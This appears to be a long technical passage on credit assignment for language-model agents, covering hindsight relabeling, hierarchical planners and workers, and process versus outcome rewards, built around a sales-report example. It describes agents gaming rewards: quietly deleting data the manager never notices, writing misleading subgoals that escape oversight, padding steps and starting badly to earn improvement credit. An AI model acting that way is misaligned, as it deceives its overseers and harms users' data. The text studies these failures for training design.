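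A rewritten run is a guess about what would have happened, so Hu and colleagues tested 40 of the workflows by giving them back to the agent. It reached the goal with 34 of them, and only two of the six failures came from impossible steps. The results were weaker on 248 questions that required gathering information from simulated colleagues. ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory, but Reflexion, which stores general notes about past attempts, was more accurate.

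For the sales report, ECHO could write a workflow for last year's rates that leaves out the deleted rows, which relabeling alone cannot do. But ECHO selects for short workflows, so if a later run adds a step to ask the manager about incomplete rows, ECHO will keep the older workflow without that step.

### Conditions for safe relabeling

When a trainer fine-tunes a model on a relabeled run, the training increases

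Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g′)

This is the policy-gradient update with a credit of +1 for every step. The effect on the sales report depends on the new request:

| New request | True of the run? | What training on it as a success reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a correct sales report | No | Opening last year's file when the user wants current rates, and deleting rows |
| Prepare a sales report at last year's rates | Yes | Opening last year's file when the user wants it, and deleting rows |
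| Prepare a sales report at last year's rates and leave out incomplete rows | Yes | Opening that file and deleting rows when the user wants both |
| Prepare a sales report at last year's rates and ask before deleting anything | No | The same as the second request, but against an explicit instruction |

**The new goal must match what the run achieved.** Removing the complaint and storing the run as a correct report would teach the agent to repeat the fault. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of runs, leaving the actions and rewards unchanged, success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to 0%.

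Checking whether a run reached its new goal is difficult. In one of Ding's examples, the user wanted a list of open issues in a software project that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the 8 recent ones, and reported "8 open issues, all recent". The new request was to list all open issues assigned to the user. Both models accepted it because the agent had found 11, even though its final summary covered only 8. The agent's written reasoning can also conflict with the new goal. For example, a note at step 6 that these are the current rates makes no sense in a run whose stated goal is to use last year's.

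**The policy must take the goal as an input.** If the request is missing from the prompt during training, the update changes π(a | s), the policy the agent uses for every request, so the wrong file also becomes more likely in the manager's next report. With the request in the prompt, the agent can learn to distinguish the two tasks. Xu and colleagues' microwave robot trained on relabeled runs, such as ones where it had put a mug inside. By the end of training, it no longer reached for the mug when told to close the door.

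The new goal must include any prohibitions that applied to the original task. Suppose the company requires the agent to ask before it deletes data. "Prepare a sales report at last year's rates" accurately describes the run and is a sensible request, but it omits that rule. Step 22, which deleted incomplete rows without asking, gets the same +1 as every other step, so the agent learns to delete such rows when it prepares these reports. Penalizing the whole run for the complaint would at least have given every step −1, including the deletion.

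Recomputing the reward instead of imitating the run would not fix this. HER gives a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, and asking the manager adds a step, so deleting the rows without asking scores higher.

Ding's method routinely drops constraints. It classifies a violated constraint as a minor error and passes the run on for relabeling. Such violations made up 30.7% of the WebArena failures. One user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant with a vegan menu that was open after 9 pm on Sundays. The relabeled request was only for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and in the explanation, the dropped conditions are described as "satisfied vacuously".

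Dropping a restriction is harmless when it is a search condition, since another user may not care about Michelin stars, but dangerous when it is a rule that applies to every task. Ding's evaluation could not distinguish these cases. Human annotators judged 97.1% of the accepted labels valid, but they did not see the original requests, so they could not know which restrictions had been dropped. Two other parts of the method offer some protection. It discards runs with catastrophic misuse of tools, though a quiet deletion in a tidy report might not qualify. It also trains the model to favour the run under the new request over the same run under the original one, which discourages the deletion in ordinary reports but not in reports at last year's rates.

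In *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, Li and Zitnik (2025) prompt their agent with a goal, a list of regions to avoid, and a marker that is 1 if the run stays out of those regions and 0 if it doesn't. They store each run twice, once listing regions it avoided and once listing regions it entered. Both copies contain the same actions, so the agent can learn what counts as a violation. When they use the agent, they always set the marker to 1. In one test with regions unlike those in training, its normalized cost was 35.7% lower than that of the best competing method, which they had retrained for the test.

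A trainer could store the sales report in the same way, with the deletion rule in the request and a marker showing that the agent broke it. The agent would also need examples of the rule being followed. The manager never noticed the deletion, so something else has to set the marker, such as a program that compares the number of rows before and after.

### When a lucky result looks like skill

Relabeling can also credit an action for a chance result. Suppose the folder contains a shortcut that opens this year's rates half the time and last year's the other half, depending on an overnight synchronisation. The agent could instead ask a colleague, who sends the right file 60% of the time and otherwise doesn't reply. Asking is the better choice because it gets the right file more often.

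Suppose the agent uses the shortcut in 100 runs that need this year's rates and 100 that need last year's. Half of each group fail, and the trainer relabels each failure with the year the agent got. The data for this year's rates then contain the original 100 runs, with 50 successes, plus 50 relabeled successes from the other group. The shortcut appears to work in 100 of 150 runs, or 67%. When the colleague doesn't reply, there is no report to relabel, so asking stays at 60% and the agent learns to prefer the shortcut.

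In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that this bias can be extreme. They add an action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, HER treats the action as a good way to get there, and the agent learns to choose it every time. They also prove that HER has no such bias if each action always has the same result in the same situation and every goal is reachable.

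Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the problem as survivorship bias. In their driving simulation, an agent trained with HER learned to run red lights. They derive the size of the distortion, which in simplified form is

P(result | action, new goal) = P(result | action) × P(new goal | result) / P(new goal | action)

The shortcut has a 0.5 chance of getting this year's rates. The trainer chooses "this year's rates" as a new goal only after the agent gets them, so the fraction is 1/0.5 and the apparent chance is 1. USHER estimates these probabilities and gives less weight to results that relabeling makes too common. It also mixes in goals chosen at random, because calculating some weights would otherwise require dividing by zero.

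A simulated robot that threw a ball in occasional wind hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On a physical robot with a blocked path, USHER succeeded in six out of ten attempts and HER in four, but ten attempts are too few to show much. USHER's proof assumes that the agent can see everything that affects the result, which is not true of the overnight synchronisation.

Neither AgentHER nor ECHO corrects for luck. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) has the agent attempt the relabeled task again, which would help to detect lucky successes. If the shortcut opened the wrong file the second time, the trainer would know the first result was unreliable.

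### When a correction supplies the label

If the manager writes "you used last year's rates", the correction already contains the new goal, so the trainer doesn't need a model to guess what the run achieved. Checking the log is still worthwhile in case the manager is mistaken.

"Use the March rates" describes the report the manager wanted, so it cannot label the failed run and is more useful for making a new one. *MemeMind* (2026) keeps the original request and uses a known answer to plan and carry out a new attempt, instead of changing the goal to fit the failure. The sales agent could prepare the report again with the March rates, and the trainer could store that run under the original request once it passed the necessary checks.

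"The euro figures are wrong" supplies neither. "Prepare a report with wrong euro figures" would be a true label, but nobody will make that request. That label might still help the agent distinguish good reports from bad ones, as in the method that pairs wrong answers with instructions to give them. To write a more useful label, a person or model has to read the log and see which year's rates the agent used. That is easier than finding the cause of the complaint, because the label only has to describe the run.

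A rating can also become part of the request. Zhang and colleagues suggest instructions such as one for an answer that ranks at about 75% of the training data. A trainer could label each report with the manager's score and later ask the agent for a five-out-of-five report. But if the manager gives top marks to tidy tables with missing rows, the agent will learn to delete rows when asked for a high score.

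## Splitting a long task into levels

Relabeling changes the stated goal of a run but leaves its 40 steps in one sequence. A developer can also split the task into levels before the run starts. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a planner chooses subtasks such as "convert the sales to euros", and a worker chooses the actions to carry them out. Both can be parts of the same language model. When a complaint arrives, the trainer can first look for the subtask that went wrong, then for the step within it.

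### Treating a subtask as one action

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a subtask an option and define it by three parts:

- the situations in which it can start
- a policy for choosing actions while it runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation

An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. In the sales report, "convert the sales to euros" could start once the agent has opened a sales table and a rates file, and stop once every row has a euro figure. An option can also have a time limit as part of its stopping rule.

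The planner can then learn as if the whole subtask were one action. If a subtask takes N steps and moves the agent from situation s to situation s′, the planner's prediction error is

error = discounted rewards during the subtask + γᴺ · V(s′) − V(s)

where V is the expected return. Suppose the sales report has five stages of eight steps, and ignore discounting. In a run with the wrong exchange-rate file, the expected return is −0.25 at the start and −0.95 after the first stage, so the first stage has an error of −0.70. The next three stages have errors of zero, and the last has −0.05, when the complaint finally arrives.

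Splitting a task into stages also leaves fewer decisions between a bad result and the earlier decisions that may have led to it. When many algorithms update an earlier decision, they multiply each later error by a factor λ for every decision in between. With λ = 0.95, an error at step 40 has a weight of 0.175 in the update to step 6, while an error in the fifth stage has a weight of 0.95⁴, or 0.81, in the update to the first stage.

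### From 40 candidates to 13

| Stage | Steps | Subtask | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Collect the sales data and exchange rates | Wrong rates file at step 6 |
| 2 | 9–16 | Convert the sales to euros | None |
| 3 | 17–24 | Clean the table | Rows deleted at step 22 |
| 4 | 25–32 | Calculate the totals | None |
| 5 | 33–40 | Format and deliver the report | None |

Without stages, anyone looking for the cause of the complaint has 40 steps to check. With stages, they check at most 13 items, the five stages and then the eight steps of one stage. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, also argues that it is easier to tell whether a segment is complete, and that this narrows the search for smaller mistakes. Repeatedly halving the run would take only about six tests, but each test requires reruns, whereas a person can read 13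 entries in a log.

Splitting the task into levels saves more tests when two faults matter only in combination. If the faults are in different stages, the trainer can test 10 pairs of stages and then 64 pairs of steps, instead of all 780 pairs of steps.

All of this depends on choosing the right stage. The euro figures first become wrong in stage 2, where the agent does the arithmetic correctly but uses the wrong rates. A reader who blames stage 2 will examine its eight steps without finding the fault. A reader who picks the right stage 80% of the time, and then the right step 80% of the time, finds the fault in only 64% of runs. Checking each stage's output helps if the check covers the relevant property, such as the date of the rates.

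A poor division into subtasks can also make the agent perform worse. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a robot that chose every movement separately might have found.

### Dividing the value between subtasks

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, splits the value of choosing a subtask into two parts:

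Q(parent task, s, subtask) = V(subtask, s) + C(parent task, s, subtask)

Here V is the reward the agent expects during the subtask, and C is the reward it expects after the subtask until it finishes the parent task. Dietterich's example is a taxi on a small grid that loses 1 point per action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. Suppose the taxi needs two actions to fetch the passenger and eight to deliver them. For the fetching subtask, V is −2 and C is 20 − 8, or 12, so the total is 10. A longer delivery route would change C but not V.

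Levels alone did not speed up learning in a version of the taxi task where passengers sometimes changed their destination. MAXQ took longer to converge than an ordinary learner without levels, but became about twice as fast when each subtask could ignore irrelevant information, such as the destination while the taxi is still fetching the passenger. The ordinary learner eventually overtook it because MAXQ's taxi was slow to respond when the destination changed in the middle of a subtask. Dietterich removed this disadvantage by gradually letting the taxi reconsider its subtask after every action.

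A language-model worker could ignore irrelevant information in a similar way if it received only its instruction and the files it needs. But if the planner doesn't pass on the rule about asking before deleting data, the worker that cleans the table won't have it.

Dietterich also describes a reward that reaches the wrong level. Suppose the taxi has a fuel tank and loses 20 points if it runs out. This happens while the taxi is driving, so the driving subtask gets the penalty, although it only follows a route. The decision to refuel should have been made at the top level. Dietterich proposes that the programmer divide the reward by hand and send the fuel penalty to the top level. He expected this to be easy in most tasks, but left an automatic method for future research.

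### Sending a correction to the planner or the worker

Sometimes a person's correction shows which level made the mistake. If the manager writes "I wanted sales by product, not by country", the plan was wrong. The trainer should give negative credit to the planner's choice of subtask and none to the worker, which did as instructed. If the manager writes "you were right to convert to euros, but you used last year's rates", the plan was right and the worker needs training.

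"The euro figures are wrong" leaves this open. The worker may have picked the wrong file, or the planner may have told it to use last year's rates. A trainer who guesses can make two mistakes:

| Who was at fault | Who gets the blame | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Planner | To avoid a sensible subtask |
| Planner | Worker | To disregard an instruction |

In the first case, the planner becomes less likely to ask for a conversion and may start delivering reports in local currencies. Complaints about the euro figures would then stop because the reports no longer contain any. The worker still opens the wrong file whenever it has to convert something, and now has fewer opportunities to learn.

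In the second case, the worker followed its instruction exactly, and the penalty makes it less likely to do so again. When somebody does want last year's rates, the worker may open a different file. The planner, however, keeps giving the same bad instruction. After many such corrections, the planner's instructions may have little influence on what the worker does.

The easiest way to settle an unclear case is to read the instruction the planner wrote. If it was ambiguous, the trainer can keep the plan and let the worker retry several times. If some attempts produce correct figures, the plan was workable. If they all fail, the trainer can try another plan, though a weak worker may fail every time even with a good plan.

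Which level made the mistake also depends on where the designer drew the line between levels. OpenClaw-RL (Wang et al.) gives "you should have checked the file first" as an example of a message with a directive signal. The planner left out the check if checking files is a subtask of its own, but the worker did if it is one step in collecting the data.

In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi and colleagues use spoken corrections to retrain only the high-level policy. A person watching the robot tells it what to do, and the low-level policy, which already follows verbal instructions, carries out the correction immediately. The high-level policy later learns to give such instructions itself. Even the correction of a clumsy movement can train the high-level policy, because it can learn to say "move a bit to the left". But this only works if the low-level policy can carry out the instruction correctly.

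### When the worker has changed since the run

The developer may have retrained the worker by the time a delayed correction arrives. The same instruction would then lead to different actions, so the old run would be misleading evidence about the planner's choice.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes training simulated four-legged robots with a method called HIRO. A planner regularly sets a target position for the robot's body and limbs. The worker gets more reward the closer it comes to the target, while the planner gets the reward for the task itself. The problem is that the planner's old records go out of date as the worker learns.

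To reuse those records, HIRO keeps the actions and the task reward but replaces the planner's target. It picks whichever of ten candidates would make the current worker most likely to repeat the old actions. The candidates are the original target, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations around that change. Hindsight experience replay would instead use whatever the robot reached as the goal. In a maze test in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), relabeling in HIRO's style worked better than a hindsight-based method.

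HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block out of the way, and 66% at one that required pushing a block into a gap to cross it. An agent without levels made almost no progress. Relabeling clearly helped on the two block tasks, but HIRO often did well without it on easier tasks. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the need for relabeling. This did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needed new movements as it reached new places.

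Suppose the planner wrote "clean the table", and an older worker deleted the incomplete rows. A newer worker asks before deleting anything. If the manager later notices the missing rows, penalizing "clean the table" would discourage an instruction that is now safe. HIRO's approach would change the recorded instruction to something like "delete the incomplete rows", which would make the new worker do what the old one did. The planner would then learn to avoid that instruction. But the relabeled record no longer shows that the old worker was at fault, so the trainer should also keep the original.

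### Levels in language-model agents

For a language model, each step is itself a long sequence of tokens. Zhang calls the credit problem "doubly hierarchical", because a trainer has to find the turn that mattered and then the tokens within it. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, use one level for each. A critic, which is a network that predicts returns, learns the value of whole turns from stored runs. The trainer then uses the critic's advantage for a turn as the reward for writing it:

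token update = advantage of the turn × Σ ∇log π(token | earlier text)

In Twenty Questions, where the agent guesses a hidden word, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. Some of this gain comes from reusing old runs, which PPO discards, rather than from splitting the task into levels. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a token-level critic's error is γ√L times as large as a turn-level critic's, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For L = 64 and γ = 0.95, it is 7.6 times as large.

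ArCHer would leave all 40 candidates in the sales report, because its upper level consists of the 40 steps. It estimates an advantage for each step and, in its basic version, gives that value to every token in the step.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, group the steps into stages that the agent chooses as it works. At every turn, a single model writes whether it will keep or switch its subgoal, what the subgoal is, and what action it will take. Each of these three decisions gets its own advantage. For the switch, the formula is

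(q − β) × (expected return with a new subgoal − expected return with the old one)

where q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability of switching. If β is 0.2 and a new subgoal would raise the expected return by 0.20, switching gets an advantage of 0.16 and keeping the old subgoal gets −0.04.

The advantage of an action takes into account only the rewards up to the end of the current stage, plus the critic's estimate for what follows. This matters for a late complaint. Suppose the manager complains about exchange rates for the first time, so the critic has not yet learned that the wrong file is a problem. Its estimate stays at −0.25 until the complaint arrives. Without discounting and with λ = 1, the complaint has these effects:

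| Decision | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Each of the five subgoals | −0.75 |
| Picking the wrong file at step 6 | 0 |
| Adding page numbers at step 39 | −0.75 |

The first complaint therefore penalizes the whole plan and the last eight actions, but not the action that caused the problem. As similar complaints accumulate, the critic lowers its estimates for earlier stages, and the penalty can reach step 6. With perfect estimates and enough runs, HiPER's updates are correct on average. A trainer with only one complaint could do better by assigning the blame manually, for example by setting the subgoals' advantages to zero if the worker was at fault. Peng and colleagues trained on automatic task rewards, so their results do not show how well HiPER would work with human corrections.

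They did test how much of the gain comes from asking the agent to write subgoals. These are success rates on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Not applicable | 95.3% |

HiPER scored 8.6 percentage points higher than ordinary GiGPO, but the new prompt alone raised GiGPO's score by 4.4 points. The remaining 4.2 points are uncertain, since each figure is an average of three training runs and GiGPO's runs varied by about 3.6 points. On tasks that involve moving two objects, where splitting the task into levels should help most, GiGPO with the new prompt scored 92.9% and HiPER scored 91.3%.

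With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, the simulated online shop, while GiGPO with the ordinary prompt reached 90.8% and 75.2%. But an agent can do equally well without explicit levels. With the smaller model, RELACE and GACA scored slightly higher than HiPER on ALFWorld and 8 to 10 points higher on WebShop, though the training set-ups differ. These tasks also take at most about 50 steps, and levels may be more useful in longer ones.

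### Do levels prevent unintended objectives?

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow an agent's reasoning at the level of subtasks and correct it there. A manager who reads the five subgoals can object before stage 3 begins if the planner writes "delete the incomplete rows", but has no reason to object if it writes "clean the table". The subgoals are therefore useful for oversight only if they describe what the worker will do, and neither of the usual ways to reward a worker ensures this.

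HIRO rewards the worker only for reaching the subgoal. A language-model worker trained this way could exploit the subgoal's wording. If the subgoal is "produce a table with no missing fields", the quickest way to satisfy it is to delete the incomplete rows.

Even a carefully written subgoal can have this problem. Dietterich describes a robot that has to go from one room to a goal in the next. If its first subtask is to leave the room, it takes the nearest door, even when another door would get it to the goal sooner. If the second subtask counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room, it may walk back and forth between the rooms forever, completing every subtask without reaching the goal. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and hard to avoid in complex tasks.

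HiPER rewards actions for their effect on the final result, so the worker gains nothing by exploiting the wording of a subgoal. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the subgoal is accurate, so an agent that writes "clean the table" and then deletes rows gets the same reward as one that writes "delete rows". Peng and colleagues found that their agent learned meaningful subgoals without any examples. However, a misleading subgoal has little benefit in a simulated kitchen, and in other tasks it might help an agent avoid complaints.

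The planner can also choose subgoals that are easy to pass. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every completed subgoal. A planner that sets five demanding subgoals, each with an 80% chance of success, earns an average of 0.4 in bonuses and loses an average of 0.25 to complaints. A planner that sets 20 trivial subgoals, such as "open the folder", earns 2.0 in bonuses and still has a higher total reward even if the manager always complains. Without the bonus, the planner's reward depends only on complaints, so it still has no reason to keep the incomplete rows.

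Some faults don't belong to any one stage. Suppose the planner tells the worker to "open the exchange-rate file" in stage 1 and to "convert the sales using the open file" in stage 2. Neither instruction mentions the year, so the worker follows both and passes each stage's check but uses rates from the wrong year. A trainer who has to blame one stage will penalize a worker that followed its instructions. A check between the stages could catch the error by comparing the dates of the rates with the dates of the sales. A row count at the start and end would reveal the deletion, even if the check for stage 3 looks only for missing fields.

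## Rewarding steps or rewarding results

A check after each stage of the sales report scores part of a run before anyone sees the result. Process supervision goes further and scores every step, while outcome supervision scores only the result. Either kind of score can come from a person, a program or a trained model. A model that scores results is called an outcome reward model, and one that scores steps is called a process reward model (PRM).

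A delayed correction is easy to use as outcome supervision, because the trainer can score the whole run −1 based on the manager's complaint. Process supervision needs a label for each of the 40 steps, which the complaint doesn't provide. If somebody traces the complaint to step 6, the trainer has one negative label and can reasonably mark steps 1 to 5 as sound. Steps 7 to 40 remain unlabelled, including the deletion at step 22.

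### Early comparisons in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the solutions with right answers for wrong steps.

| Method | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
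| Train on the model's own solutions that reach the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Train on solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| The same, with an outcome reward model choosing among 96 solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| The same, with a PRM choosing among 96 solutions | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on results alone produced almost as many right answers as training to imitate people and needed far less labelling, but the reasoning was worse. One solution reached the right number of face masks using the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for wrong steps are rough because the human raters often disagreed.

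The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at catching bad reasoning. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other subjects, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. In the sales report, by contrast, deleting the rows is a wrong step that the manager never notices.

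Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, harder problems and many more human labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. On recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions per question, it picked a correct solution for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model.

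The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They trained smaller reward models on one set of solutions, which the large PRM labeled either step by step or as a whole. The models trained on step labels still did clearly better. But Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, and did not test what a model would learn from training on those scores.

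Their labelers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. This loses little information in mathematics, where later lines usually build on the mistake. In the sales report, a labeler would stop at step 6 and never reach the deleted rows.

### Making step labels without people

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labelers with sampling. From each step of a solution, a model writes eight endings, and a program checks their answers. The step's soft label is the share of endings with the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise.

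With these step labels, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step labels added about two points on each.

Suppose a trainer could do the same for the sales report, restoring every program and file before each new ending. These are the expected labels in a run that picks the wrong exchange-rate file:

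| Step | Soft label | Chance that the hard label is 1 | Change in soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Opened the folder | 0.75 | Almost 100% | 0 |
| 6: Picked the wrong file | 0.05 | 34% | −0.70 |
| 22: Deleted incomplete rows | 0.05 | 34% | 0 |
| 39: Added page numbers | 0.05 | 34% | 0 |

Under the hard label, the wrong file often counts as a good step, because only one of the eight endings has to succeed, even by luck. The soft label drops at step 6 and stays equally low at every later step. Only the drop identifies step 6 as the mistake, so a trainer who used the label itself as the reward would also penalise the later work on page numbers.

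*AgentPRM* (2025) makes a related distinction for agents by scoring both a step's promise, which is the expected chance of later success, and its progress, which takes into account how the step depends on earlier steps. A PRM that has learned to predict promise can score a new run without reruns, but training it still requires many finished runs with known results.

Another approach gets step rewards from outcome labels without sampling any endings. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains one copy of a language model, π_φ, and keeps another, π_ref, fixed. The reward for a whole answer is

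r(answer) = β · log [π_φ(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

where β sets the scale. Training makes this number high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the reward divides itself among the steps:

r(step) = β · Σ log [π_φ(token | earlier text) / π_ref(token | earlier text)], over the tokens in the step

If π_φ gives the wrong file a probability of 0.1 and π_ref gives it 0.3, choosing that file gets a reward of −1.10β. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that uses such rewards during reinforcement learning, updates them from the results of new runs, and adds them to the reward for the final result.

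### What these labels leave out

All three methods learn what a good step is from results, so they cannot apply a stricter standard than whoever checks the results. A deletion that the manager never notices gets no blame, and it gets credit if tidy tables draw fewer complaints. The trainer then has 40 labels instead of one, but they add no information beyond the manager's original opinion.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for correctly predicting whether a solution is right also gets better at checking individual steps. The argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, and this assumption fails for the deleted rows.

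Even with a reliable answer check, sampled labels are imprecise. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that PRMs trained on them were much worse at identifying the wrong step than one trained on human labels, despite efforts to add more data.

A program can sometimes check a step directly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checks based on the declared properties of each operation's inputs and outputs, so no model has to predict whether the step was right. For the sales report, a row count after every step would catch the deletion without the manager's help, but it would miss an agent that kept the rows and filled the missing fields with zeros.

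### Adding step scores to the result

Many trainers use both kinds of reward. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues give step t the reward

reward = o + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

where o is the score for the final result and each v is a judge's vote of +1, 0 or −1 on that same step. They then compare the reward with those for the same step number in other runs of the task.

They tested this on an agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics problems and on one that operated a computer through its screen. The mathematics agent scored 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.19 with results alone. The screen agent scored 0.33 with the combined reward and 0.31 with results alone, but they measured this small gain on tasks the agent had trained on. Running the judge takes extra computing power.

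The sum is only as useful as the judge's votes. The judge gives +1 for opening either exchange-rate file, because both open without an error, so the votes cancel when runs are compared, leaving the ordinary GRPO advantage. In the deletion example, the votes can do harm. Suppose four of eight runs delete the rows, four ask the manager first, and the manager accepts all eight reports. If the judge gives the deletion +1 and the question 0 because its result is unclear, the deletion gets an advantage of +1 and asking gets −1. Outcome supervision would have favored neither.

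Step rewards can help most when an agent rarely gets far enough to learn from results. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* gives separate credit to each turn of a search task. The agent trained this way always ran its search tool successfully and gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time. The comparison agents failed to use the tool and gave exactly the right answer 20% to 30% of the time.

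Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, examined the same question in four kinds of film-trailer editing. A language model scored each turn, and the trainer compared the score with those for the same turn in other runs. The advantage was

advantage = advantage from the result + λ · advantage from the turn's score

They either kept λ at 0.5 throughout 50 training updates or reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

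| Training | All tasks | Fine Cut, the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Results only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Results and turns, fixed weight | Lower than results only on three of the four task types | 0.239 |
| Results and turns, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 |

The turn scores encouraged the agent to inspect its footage, which helped early on. When the weight on these scores stayed fixed, the agent later began to reason at excessive length and make redundant tool calls, and its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. Removing the turn scores partway through training kept the early benefit. The gain was largest on Fine Cut, where runs averaged more than 60 turns, but that test had only 26 tasks, and language models judged all the results.

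Assigning credit even more finely did not help. The agent's overall score fell to 0.044 when it was instead trained to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that was given suggestions for every turn.

### Credit for a first attempt and its correction

When an agent revises its work after feedback, the trainer has to divide credit between the first attempt and the revision. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, studied this with a model that writes code to reproduce a picture. The model writes a program, sees the drawing or error it produces, and writes a second version. If S₀ and S₁ are the scores of the two versions, the credits are

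- first attempt: S₁
- correction: S₁ − S₀

Rewarding both the first attempt and the correction for improvement would be a mistake, because the agent would get more reward by starting badly. If the final drawing scores 0.8, a first attempt that scored 0.6 leaves an improvement of 0.2, while one that scored 0.1 leaves 0.7. Improvement is a fair measure of the correction, because the first attempt's score, S₀, is already fixed when the model starts correcting.

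On 945 new pictures, the trained model's first attempts produced a valid drawing 92.70% of the time, compared with 88.25% for a model that started from the same point and trained for the same number of further iterations on single attempts. Second attempts added little on average, raising the trained model's rate to 92.80%. They usually helped when the first drawing was poor, but often made the result worse when it was already good.

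Crediting the correction with S₁ instead of S₁ − S₀ would have changed the sign of its advantage in 37.2% of recorded runs. When Tian and colleagues trained with S₁, the model began writing very long programs that mostly failed to run. They tested one model on one kind of task, so this may not happen with other models or tasks.

The manager's reactions can create the same incentive. People may be pleased when an agent fixes something quickly, and rewarding that reaction alone gives the agent a reason to leave something to fix. The trainer should credit the original report with the quality of the final version, and the revision with the difference in quality between the two versions. Neither credit will reflect the deleted rows unless the quality score accounts for them.

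### How padding earns reward

Suppose a trainer gives the sales agent +0.1 for every step that looks sensible. A 20-step run earns 2.0 and a 40-step run earns 4.0. If the longer run leads to a complaint and loses 1, it still scores higher, with 3.0. The agent can learn to open files it doesn't need and check the same total twice.

Models rewarded for their steps sometimes learn to pad or repeat them. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), some models that earned reward for longer reasoning padded it with blank lines or identical steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned step rewards for criticising answers and learned to repeat the same criticism. Its step reward rose as its outcome reward fell.

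A cap can remove the incentive to pad. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a fixed bonus for at least three lines of reasoning, so a fourth line earned nothing more. The model still wrote about six lines on average, and its correct answers contained more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones, which suggests it was not simply padding.

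### Step rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive without a cap. The trainer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

Fₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Take γ = 1 and add up these extra rewards from step t to the end of the run. Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

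Fₜ + Fₜ₊₁ + … = Φ(end) − Φ(sₜ)

If the trainer sets Φ(end) to zero, the return from step t changes by −Φ(sₜ). That amount depends on the situation but not on what the agent does next, so every action's return shifts by the same amount and the advantages stay the same. With discounting, the intermediate terms still cancel.

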